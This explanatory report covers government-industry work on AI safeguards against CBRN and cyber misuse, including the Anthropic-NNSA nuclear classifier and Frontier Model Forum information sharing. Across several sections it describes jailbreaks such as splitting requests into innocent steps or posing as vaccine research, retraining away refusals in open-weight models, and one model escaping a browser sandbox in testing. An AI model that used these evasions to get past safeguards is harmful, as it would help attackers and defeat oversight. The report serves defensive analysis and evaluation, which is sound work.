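# Government-industry partnerships on AI safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and sharing them through the Frontier Model Forum

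## What are safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and who builds and tests them?

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or very large damage. The main concerns are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and large cyberattacks. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. Most safeguards are built by frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. Government agencies have helped build some safeguards and test others. Since March 2025, six large American developers have also had a formal agreement to tell one another about weaknesses and threats they find.

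Misuse of AI requires a person who intends harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, separates this malicious use from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as job losses. A chatbot that gives a laboratory worker wrong safety advice has malfunctioned, and any resulting harm is an accident. A model escaping human control also counts as a malfunction.

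When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, does something its operator never wanted, it can be hard to tell misuse from the agent's own misbehavior. Three US agencies addressed this in October 2026, in guidance on agents that break their operators' rules. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance counts an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that a hacker has tricked with hidden instructions therefore counts as misuse. The distinction affects the choice of safeguard because checking users' identities doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, although some monitoring tools help with both problems.

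### The layers a request passes through

Before training a model, developers can filter weapons-related text out of its training data. But the papers that would help someone modify a virus also help with vaccines, and a user can paste the missing information into the conversation. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit industry body for frontier AI safety and security, describes both problems in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Developers therefore rely more on safeguards that act once the model is in use.

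The first safeguards control who can use a model. A developer can block users in countries under sanctions, release a new model to a small group before everyone else, or require proof of identity for the most sensitive capabilities. It can also give verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Users can evade these checks by hiding their country with a virtual private network or using a stolen identity, and identity checks disadvantage honest people who want to stay anonymous. In mid-2025, the FMF's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed.

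A request from a user with access then reaches the model, which has been through refusal training. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, alongside examples of helpful and harmless answers, and then reward the responses preferred by human raters or by other AI systems working from written principles. This training changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests. Attackers can still reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped. A jailbreak can rephrase the request or split it into harmless-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Training against known jailbreaks helps the model resist them, but attackers then look for others. Too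 much refusal training also makes the model turn away ordinary medical questions.

Much of the difficulty comes from questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released a test of 600 such questions in chemistry, developed in partnership with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered in most cases even when they had marked a question as potentially dual-use, and that their willingness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. These are the company's own results, and an answer to an ambiguous question is not necessarily dangerous.

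Classifiers are separate AI systems meant to catch what refusal training lets through. They label a conversation as harmful or benign so that the developer can block or review it. A classifier may check the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both, and some can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. The simplest classifier to set up is an ordinary language model instructed to look for harmful content. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to build but usually needs less computing power to run. A probe, which is a very small classifier that analyzes the model's internal calculations instead of its words, needs even less.

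Two figures describe how well a classifier works. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations it flags. A stricter setting generally raises both. On a service with ten million benign conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 100,000 wrong flags daily, and with a biology classifier most of those would affect people who study or work in biology.

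Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it can respond to a flag by giving the model extra instructions on the spot to steer the answer, and that it stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

Account monitoring looks for misuse that a user has spread over many conversations or several accounts so that no single prompt looks alarming. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then examines the summaries together for each account. It also compares activity with typical usage to find unusual spikes. Human reviewers take some of the cases that automated systems cannot settle. At Microsoft, for instance, authorised employees assess flagged content on the Azure OpenAI service. People judge ambiguous material better than software does, at least for now, but they are slow, and human review lets a stranger read what a user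 may have thought private. The consequences for the user range from a warning to a closed account and, in severe cases, a referral to law enforcement.

No single layer is reliable, so developers stack several. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same disguise fools all three layers, one in ten still gets through. This is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". Only testing can show whether a given set of layers has that property.

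In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that only two of the measures it listed, refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, appeared in every member's safety framework.

### Why open-weight models are different

Nearly everything above assumes that the model runs on computers the developer controls. But anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and use it without an account. No classifier reads the conversation unless the user installs one, and nobody monitors use for suspicious patterns. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the user can remove it with further training, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples, according to research that the Frontier Model Forum cites. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the developer cannot recall copies on private machines.

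Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that companies planning to publish a model's weights should set more cautious limits on dangerous capabilities before release, because afterwards they can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll back the release. One of the two organisations behind the paper, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer that releases open models itself. The paper also notes that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors.

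Filtering the training data is a partial exception to this, since a user cannot simply bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful examples from the data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken some useful abilities.

Publishing weights is still useful because researchers can inspect the model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and people without the money to train a model can adapt one. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. If a dangerous capability appears first in a commercial model with strong safeguards, those safeguards may delay wider access to it by about that long, unless open-weight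 developers take precautions of their own.

### Who works with whom

Four organizations matter here besides the developers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests AI models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that by October 2026 CAISI had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have also begun to report informally to a White House office, which has raised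 concerns about the center's independence. The fourth organization is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These organisations cooperate in three quite different ways, which a hypothetical case helps to distinguish. A user asks a commercial chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but presents the work as vaccine research and splits the request into a series of innocent-looking questions.

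One way to stop him is for a company and an agency to build a safeguard together. The existing example is a classifier that Anthropic and NNSA developed for conversations about nuclear weapons. That classifier would not flag this user's questions, which are about biology, so a company would need to build a similar one with an agency expert in pathogens. The agency's specialists would help the company distinguish work on a weapon from work on a vaccine, and the company would use their advice to build and run the classifier. When the user asks his questions, the classifier would flag the conversation based on the agency's knowledge, though the agency's staff may have finished their part months earlier.

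Before a model's release, or between releases, government testers at CAISI or UK AISI would put questions like the user's to it, both plainly and in disguise, and try to get a useful answer past the safeguards. This is red-teaming, an attempt, with the owner's consent, to make a system fail. The testers would tell the company which disguises worked. If one was "vaccine research in small steps" and the company fixed the fault, the user's attempt with the same disguise would fail. The testers do not build the safeguards, and under a voluntary arrangement the company still decides whether to repair, delay or release the model.

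Now suppose that he succeeds. A week later, the company's account monitoring detects the pattern, and the company closes his account. He can open another with a competitor and try the same approach there. Sharing through an industry body is meant to address this second attempt. Under the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025, the first company can pass on the jailbreak so that the others can check their own models. *FMF Information Sharing* divides the information that members share into three categories: vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members share only information, so each must still build or adjust its own defences. A developer outside the agreement is not entitled to the warning.

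If the user downloads an open-weight model instead, neither the classifier nor the warning between companies can stop him. Testing could still have helped, but only if it happened before the weights were released and the developer acted on the results.

### The 2023 commitments

The idea of sharing such information entered US policy on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that eight more signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, and finds that the companies' performance was very uneven.

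The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments made by companies. In the first, they promised internal and external red-teaming, with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks and to cyber capabilities. In the second, they agreed to work toward sharing information, with one another and with governments, on "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". To do so, they would establish or join a forum that could develop common standards and best practices. The other six cover the security of unreleased weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

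The commitments thus include external testing and an industry forum. They don't include building safeguards jointly with an agency, or any promise to give a finished safeguard to a competitor. Their scope was also narrow. For the first seven signatories, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The September version instead used each company's own most advanced model as the point of comparison.

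The White House described the promises as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). President Biden's later executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody has revoked the commitments.

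## Why would AI developers and governments need each other?

A voluntary partnership lasts only while both sides think they gain from it. The usual argument that both sides gain rests on three premises. First, AI models may give real help to someone planning mass harm. Second, governments know things about weapons and attackers that companies may not, while companies have the models, the usage records and the engineers who can change the models. Third, a company would bear only part of the loss from a disaster, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing one. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true, and they don't all support the same remedy.

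### Can current models help someone cause mass harm?

The evidence is clearest for cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can, without human involvement, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

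Astra scored 100% on a test of its ability to write attacks that exploit known security flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

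These are OpenAI's own results, and a company may profit from a reputation for powerful models. But OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to initially give only a group of testers access to its most advanced cyber functions. Those steps would be expensive if the aim were only publicity. Breaking into one browser is far short of a catastrophe, but a cyberattack needs no laboratory, so a model that can do the technical work can do much of what an attack requires.

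Biology is harder to judge, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capabilities into two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic rated the successor, Mythos 5.1, the same way, "with some uncertainty".

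Anthropic sets the risk thresholds for its model and decides whether the model has crossed them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 rating, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and carry out independent risk assessments.

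OpenAI's ratings involve similar judgement calls. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for approved biology laboratories that refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model answered 78.3% of questions correctly on one test of hazardous biological knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, the score rose to 85%, above the company's 80% guideline for "High" capability. OpenAI rated the model High in biology, one level below Critical.

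Such tests measure knowledge, but an attacker would also need to get experiments to work in a lab. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Beginners with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The gap between the last two figures suggests that beginners may not get most of the information a model can provide.

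*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Neither group received instruction or a protocol. The core tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

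The numbers are too small for this result to count as a refutation. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The data are consistent with the AI group succeeding at anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

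The AI group also showed signs of a modest benefit. More of them grew cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance), and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

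The larger problem is that the trial tested older models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, where a 2026 model recommends the right ones. Bad advice was therefore an obstacle in 2025, along with the participants' inexperience, and that obstacle is shrinking. Better advice doesn't guarantee a better result at the bench, but the trial is much stronger evidence about the chatbots of 2025 than about today's.

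It also did not cover people who already have training. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). AI may help skilled users in other ways, such as by running specialised software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on which biological design program suits a given job, and many scored near 80%. The models did worse when the question was part of a realistic project, and most could not run the study's two programs with perfect consistency. Models whose developers keep the weights private often refused the riskier tasks, so safeguards were already making some difference.

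Waiting for a decisive trial would also be risky. One of the researchers who ran the 2025 trial argues in a post for the testing organisation METR (2026) that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because recent CBRN classifiers probably took months to develop. The 2025 trial occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out before the participants had finished.

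### What each side knows

To find out whether its chatbot gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, a company needs someone who knows the correct answers, which governments keep secret. Anthropic gives this as its reason for going to the NNSA, whose staff tested Claude in a secure environment and later supplied the list of warning signs behind the nuclear classifier. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's own team to use it.

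The agency depended on the company just as much. It could not see what millions of people were asking Claude, and Anthropic did not hand over their conversations. An agency also cannot add a classifier to a company's service on its own. When Anthropic blocked the scientists, it showed what a developer can notice from usage alone. Gounder (2026) counts five such cases in *Anthropic report* and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily, without legal guardrails.

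Developers also have incomplete information. They can see the conversation, but usually not the user's laboratory orders, funding or travel. A government may be able to find those out, and they could help distinguish a weapons programme from a vaccine project that involves alarming questions. The two kinds of knowledge should therefore be more useful together, but both sides have good reasons to withhold information. An agency that shares too much may teach somebody how to build a weapon, while a company that does so exposes customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that bridging the gap between the two sides was harder than the technical work.

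How much an AI developer needs the government depends on the kind of weapon. The need is greatest for nuclear weapons, because the decisive knowledge is secret and states hold nearly all of it. Without government help, a developer can't be sure that its tests include the right questions or that the answers are graded correctly.

Much biological knowledge, by contrast, is already public. Hindustan Times reports that genetic sequencing has made recipes for biological agents widely available, and that the kit to assemble and grow dangerous proteins and viruses costs a few hundred dollars. Developers can also buy expertise in testing for the danger or get it from non-profits. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio on biology tests for its recent models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, by Sequitur Research, in which a newer OpenAI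 model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Developers can therefore do a good deal without any government agency, but a government can still add intelligence about who is trying to make a weapon, and perhaps a better sense of which published facts become dangerous in combination.

Private companies have much of the relevant skill in cybersecurity. A developer can build a test from published flaws, as Anthropic did with 1,829 of them for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying his team had worked with Anthropic all year to find and fix bugs. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model before release, but so did two other outside organisations, METR and Frontier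 Design. Private firms may not know what foreign intelligence services are planning or which flaws those services already use, but that knowledge is more useful for warnings than for building a classifier.

Anthropic presents its nuclear work as a model for other national security domains. The method may well transfer, but a company can also look for biology and cyber experts outside government, so the success of the nuclear work doesn't show that it needs a government's help in those domains.

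### Why a company might spend too little

Even a developer with perfect information might spend too little on safeguards, because it would bear only part of the losses from a disaster. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is $10 million. A company that would bear 5% of the loss expects to gain only $0.5 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard, and society misses out on a net benefit of $8 million.

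In general, society should want a safeguard when the reduction in probability times the loss exceeds the cost, but the company wants it only when the reduction times its own share of the loss exceeds the cost. In the example, the company would have to bear more than 20% of the loss to want the safeguard. If it bore only 5%, the safeguard would have to cut the risk by more than 0.04 percentage points, four times the reduction in the example.

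The government could close the gap by paying the company a little over $1.5 million. Alternatively, a liability law could raise the company's share of the loss above 20%, or a regulator could require the safeguard. An agency could also contribute staff and expertise until the company's own bill fell below $0.5 million. A partnership works this last way, so in economic terms it is a subsidy in kind. Underinvestment alone is no reason to prefer a partnership to money, liability or rules.

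The figures are invented, and nobody can measure a 0.01-percentage-point change in the chance of an event that has never happened. If the true reduction were less than 0.002 points, the safeguard would not be worth $2 million to society either. Someone who thinks chatbots don't help attackers has no reason to think companies underinvest in safeguards.

A bill of that size is realistic, at least for research. METR puts the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial at $1.9 million. Every developer can use the results, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial of whether its model helped people to plan a bioweapon. That is consistent with developers leaving the cost to others, though some of the other six may have run trials without publishing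 them, or thought cheaper tests sufficient.

The 5% share is much more doubtful. After a disaster, a company could lose its customers, face lawsuits and see its whole industry shut down, which would raise its stake in prevention. But it can't lose more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would cost far more than that.

The evidence from companies' behavior is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays an October 2026 exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei listed steps that he said showed Anthropic's priorities, including very strict biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos. thezvi agrees that these came at substantial cost. Calvin's list included heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if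 it could not show that the risk was under control. A company that bore none of the loss from a catastrophe would hardly have taken the steps Amodei listed, but Calvin's list suggests that competition still pushes Anthropic to take risks.

Two reports from August 2026 show how hard it is to recognise underinvestment from outside. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that the company itself disclosed. Thorough checks cost money, whether or not anyone meant to save it. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The company may have given up safety to keep its customers, but it could equally have been correcting filters that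 were too strict, since every wrongly blocked question wastes a researcher's time and may delay a treatment. Because the company doesn't bear all of that loss either, the reasoning that leads us to expect too little protection can sometimes lead us to expect too much, if a company fears a scandal more than it values other people's research.

### Are there other ways to get the same protection?

A developer could hire outside experts with security clearances. For nuclear weapons, it would still depend on the government, which decides who gets a clearance and what the holder may tell engineers without one. Hiring outside experts works better in biology and cybersecurity, as the outside tests for OpenAI and Anthropic show. But the company pays the experts, chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so hiring them supplies missing knowledge without changing the company's incentives.

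Governments could also write and run their own tests, as Britain's institute already does. In December 2025, the institute reported that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. Any government can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before release, or with its safeguards off, requires the company's consent or a legal power to demand access.

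The United States relies on developers' consent, and an executive order of June 2026 asked them to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the testing framework was confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Thirty days would also be too short for a trial like the one in 2025, which needed eight weeks of laboratory time alone. The post for METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests, with some results arriving after release. It limits this proposal to models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten, which excludes open-weight models. The developer has to fix any problems the tests find.

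Governments can also help pay for safeguards, with or without a joint project. In November 2026 Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that Britain had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research as well as keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so not all of the money will go to safeguards. Sharing the cost reduces each company's temptation to let a competitor pay, but it also gives a public body a financial tie to companies whose products it may have to criticise.

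Or the law could require safeguards. Like the underinvestment argument, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the harm that AI development can do to other people. It concludes that self-regulation probably won't give enough protection and calls for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, but warns that badly designed rules could stifle innovation. Its authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim. The law can also place duties on people other than AI developers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which would apply to a would-be attacker whichever chatbot had helped him.

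A law can make a company willing to pay for a safeguard, but the company may still lack the knowledge to build it. If Congress required every developer to run a nuclear classifier, the engineers would still need the NNSA to tell them what to look for. For a cyber safeguard, they could often ask a private security firm instead.

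## How was the nuclear weapons classifier built, and how good is it?

In August 2025, Anthropic announced the classifier, which it had built from the NNSA's list of warning signs. NNSA staff had by then spent about a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude. In a test on invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Those results are good, but the test was too small to show how often a flag would be right in ordinary use. Since February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration has put the partnership in doubt.

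### How the NNSA and Anthropic built it

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Secrecy made sense because weapons experts can reveal sensitive information through the questions they choose to ask and the answers they mark right or wrong. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024.

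Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found in the pilot, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever gave them a dangerous answer. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at the NNSA, told Axios that national security required testing AI for outputs that "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks", which explains why the agency ran tests but not whether it found such outputs. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a safeguard, perhaps because the tests alarmed them, or because they wanted a precaution ready before stronger models arrived.

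The NNSA drew on the red-teaming to write its list of indicators, which separate conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Such a list can be sensitive, because a complete one would reveal what matters in building a weapon. Keeping the list shareable may have made the classifier less precise, since it can't rely on warning signs that were too secret to pass on.

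Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier. The company left the indicators out of its announcement and said little about the classifier's technical design.

To check the classifier, Anthropic needed conversations whose correct labels it knew. Neither user data nor classified material was available, so it used synthetic prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the cycle.

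This method let each side keep its secrets, but the test was fairly easy. The NNSA supplied the warning signs and the example questions, and it made the final decision on the labels. A high score therefore shows that the classifier learned to label questions roughly as the agency does. A real attacker's questions might differ considerably from the agency's examples, particularly if the attacker disguised them.

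Axios' later article *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a separate set of prompts for the final test. If there wasn't one, the repeated adjustments may have fitted the classifier to the prompts later used to test it, and the published rates would make it look somewhat better than it is.

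### What the test results imply

Anthropic published three figures. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts, it flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Taken together, they reveal the make-up of the test. Let *h* be the share of prompts that were harmful. The classifier labelled 94.8% of those correctly, and all of the rest, so

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962.

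This gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Given rounding in the published figures, the true share is between 71% and 75%. If the test had about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones. FedScoop's count may cover several rounds of testing, in which case the final round was smaller and its margins of error were wider than those calculated below.

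The 96% accuracy that led the announcement is the least useful of the three figures because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt in this test would have been 73% accurate. On a service where one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate despite missing every harmful conversation.

The absence of false positives is more informative, but a classifier that makes occasional mistakes could easily get through 80 benign prompts without one. If the classifier's true false-positive rate is *f* and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 80 prompts is (1 − *f*)^80, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 3.7% at the usual 95% confidence level, but it can't distinguish a rate of 3% from zero. The true detection rate for prompts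 like these could also plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

Whether a 3.7% false-positive rate is a problem depends on the base rate, the proportion of nuclear conversations that are harmful. Anthropic says only that nuclear conversations are rare but high-stakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful. Of 100,000 nuclear conversations, 100 would then be harmful, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 3,700 of the 99,900 benign ones, so only about 1 in 40 of its flags would be correct.

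That is the worst case consistent with the test results at this base rate, and actual performance may be far better. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct under other assumptions, with the detection rate held at 94.8%.

| False-positive rate | 1 in 100 nuclear conversations harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 21% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 49% | 9% | 0.9% |
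| 0.1% | 91% | 49% | 9% |

The published test results are consistent with every row of the table. To show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a single error. That looks feasible, because synthetic prompts are easy to produce and confirming that a homework question about reactor cooling is harmless doesn't require a weapons expert. The NNSA would still need to spend time on the harder cases near the boundary.

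The classifier's misses matter as well. Axios first reported the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, then corrected its article to say they were harmful conversations labelled benign. How much a miss matters depends on what Anthropic does with a flag. If a flag blocks the answer, a user can keep trying until one attempt gets through. If each attempt has an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, ten attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success. If a flag alerts a reviewer instead, a user who makes ten attempts is almost certain to be flagged at least once. Neither calculation holds if the user finds a way to disguise requests that fools the classifier every time.

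### False alarms on real traffic

Anthropic first used the classifier to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic, and described it as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The announcement doesn't give the percentage, which greatly affects how much protection the classifier provides. If it scanned a random 10% of conversations, a user with ten harmful ones would have about a 63% chance of triggering at least one flag, even if the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations it scanned.

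The classifier soon produced false positives. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. After the synthetic test, Anthropic had said the results suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Discussions of the news fall slightly outside those categories but are just as innocent, and the test evidently had too few prompts like them. Anthropic acknowledges that its test cases were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

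News events also change the base rate. When a nuclear crisis dominates the news, many more people than usual ask about warheads and enrichment, while the number of would-be bomb makers presumably stays about the same. A larger share of the flags will then be wrong just when reviewers would most want to trust the classifier, even if its error rates haven't changed.

Anthropic reports that a second review corrected these errors, identifying the exchanges as harmless. The review, which it calls hierarchical summarisation, considers several conversations together. A single question about how fast a country could build a bomb may look suspicious, but it looks like curiosity about the news when read alongside other flagged conversations that mention the same week's headlines.

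Even an imperfect second stage can help a great deal. If, in the worst case above, joint review cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, about 185 false alarms and 90 correct flags would remain. Roughly one flag in three would then be right, instead of one in 40. These two review rates are hypothetical, since Anthropic has given no figures for this stage. Several conversations can only be reviewed together after they have taken place, so this method is better for raising an alarm than for stopping an answer while Claude is still writing it.

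Anthropic reports that the classifier caught some real attempts to get harmful content, though its example comes from its own staff. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers weren't trying to look innocent, as a real attacker would. Anthropic didn't say how many prompts the classifier missed, or how many flags on ordinary users were correct. Without those counts, its statement that the classifier "still performed well" is hard to check.

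### Is knowledge what a bomb-maker lacks?

Even a perfect nuclear classifier is useful only if a chatbot's answers would otherwise bring someone closer to a weapon. They may not, because developers train their models largely on public text, and a model that wasn't trained on a classified design can't reproduce it. If a model fails to answer an expert's questions, it may lack the information, in which case the failure is weak evidence of how good its safeguards are.

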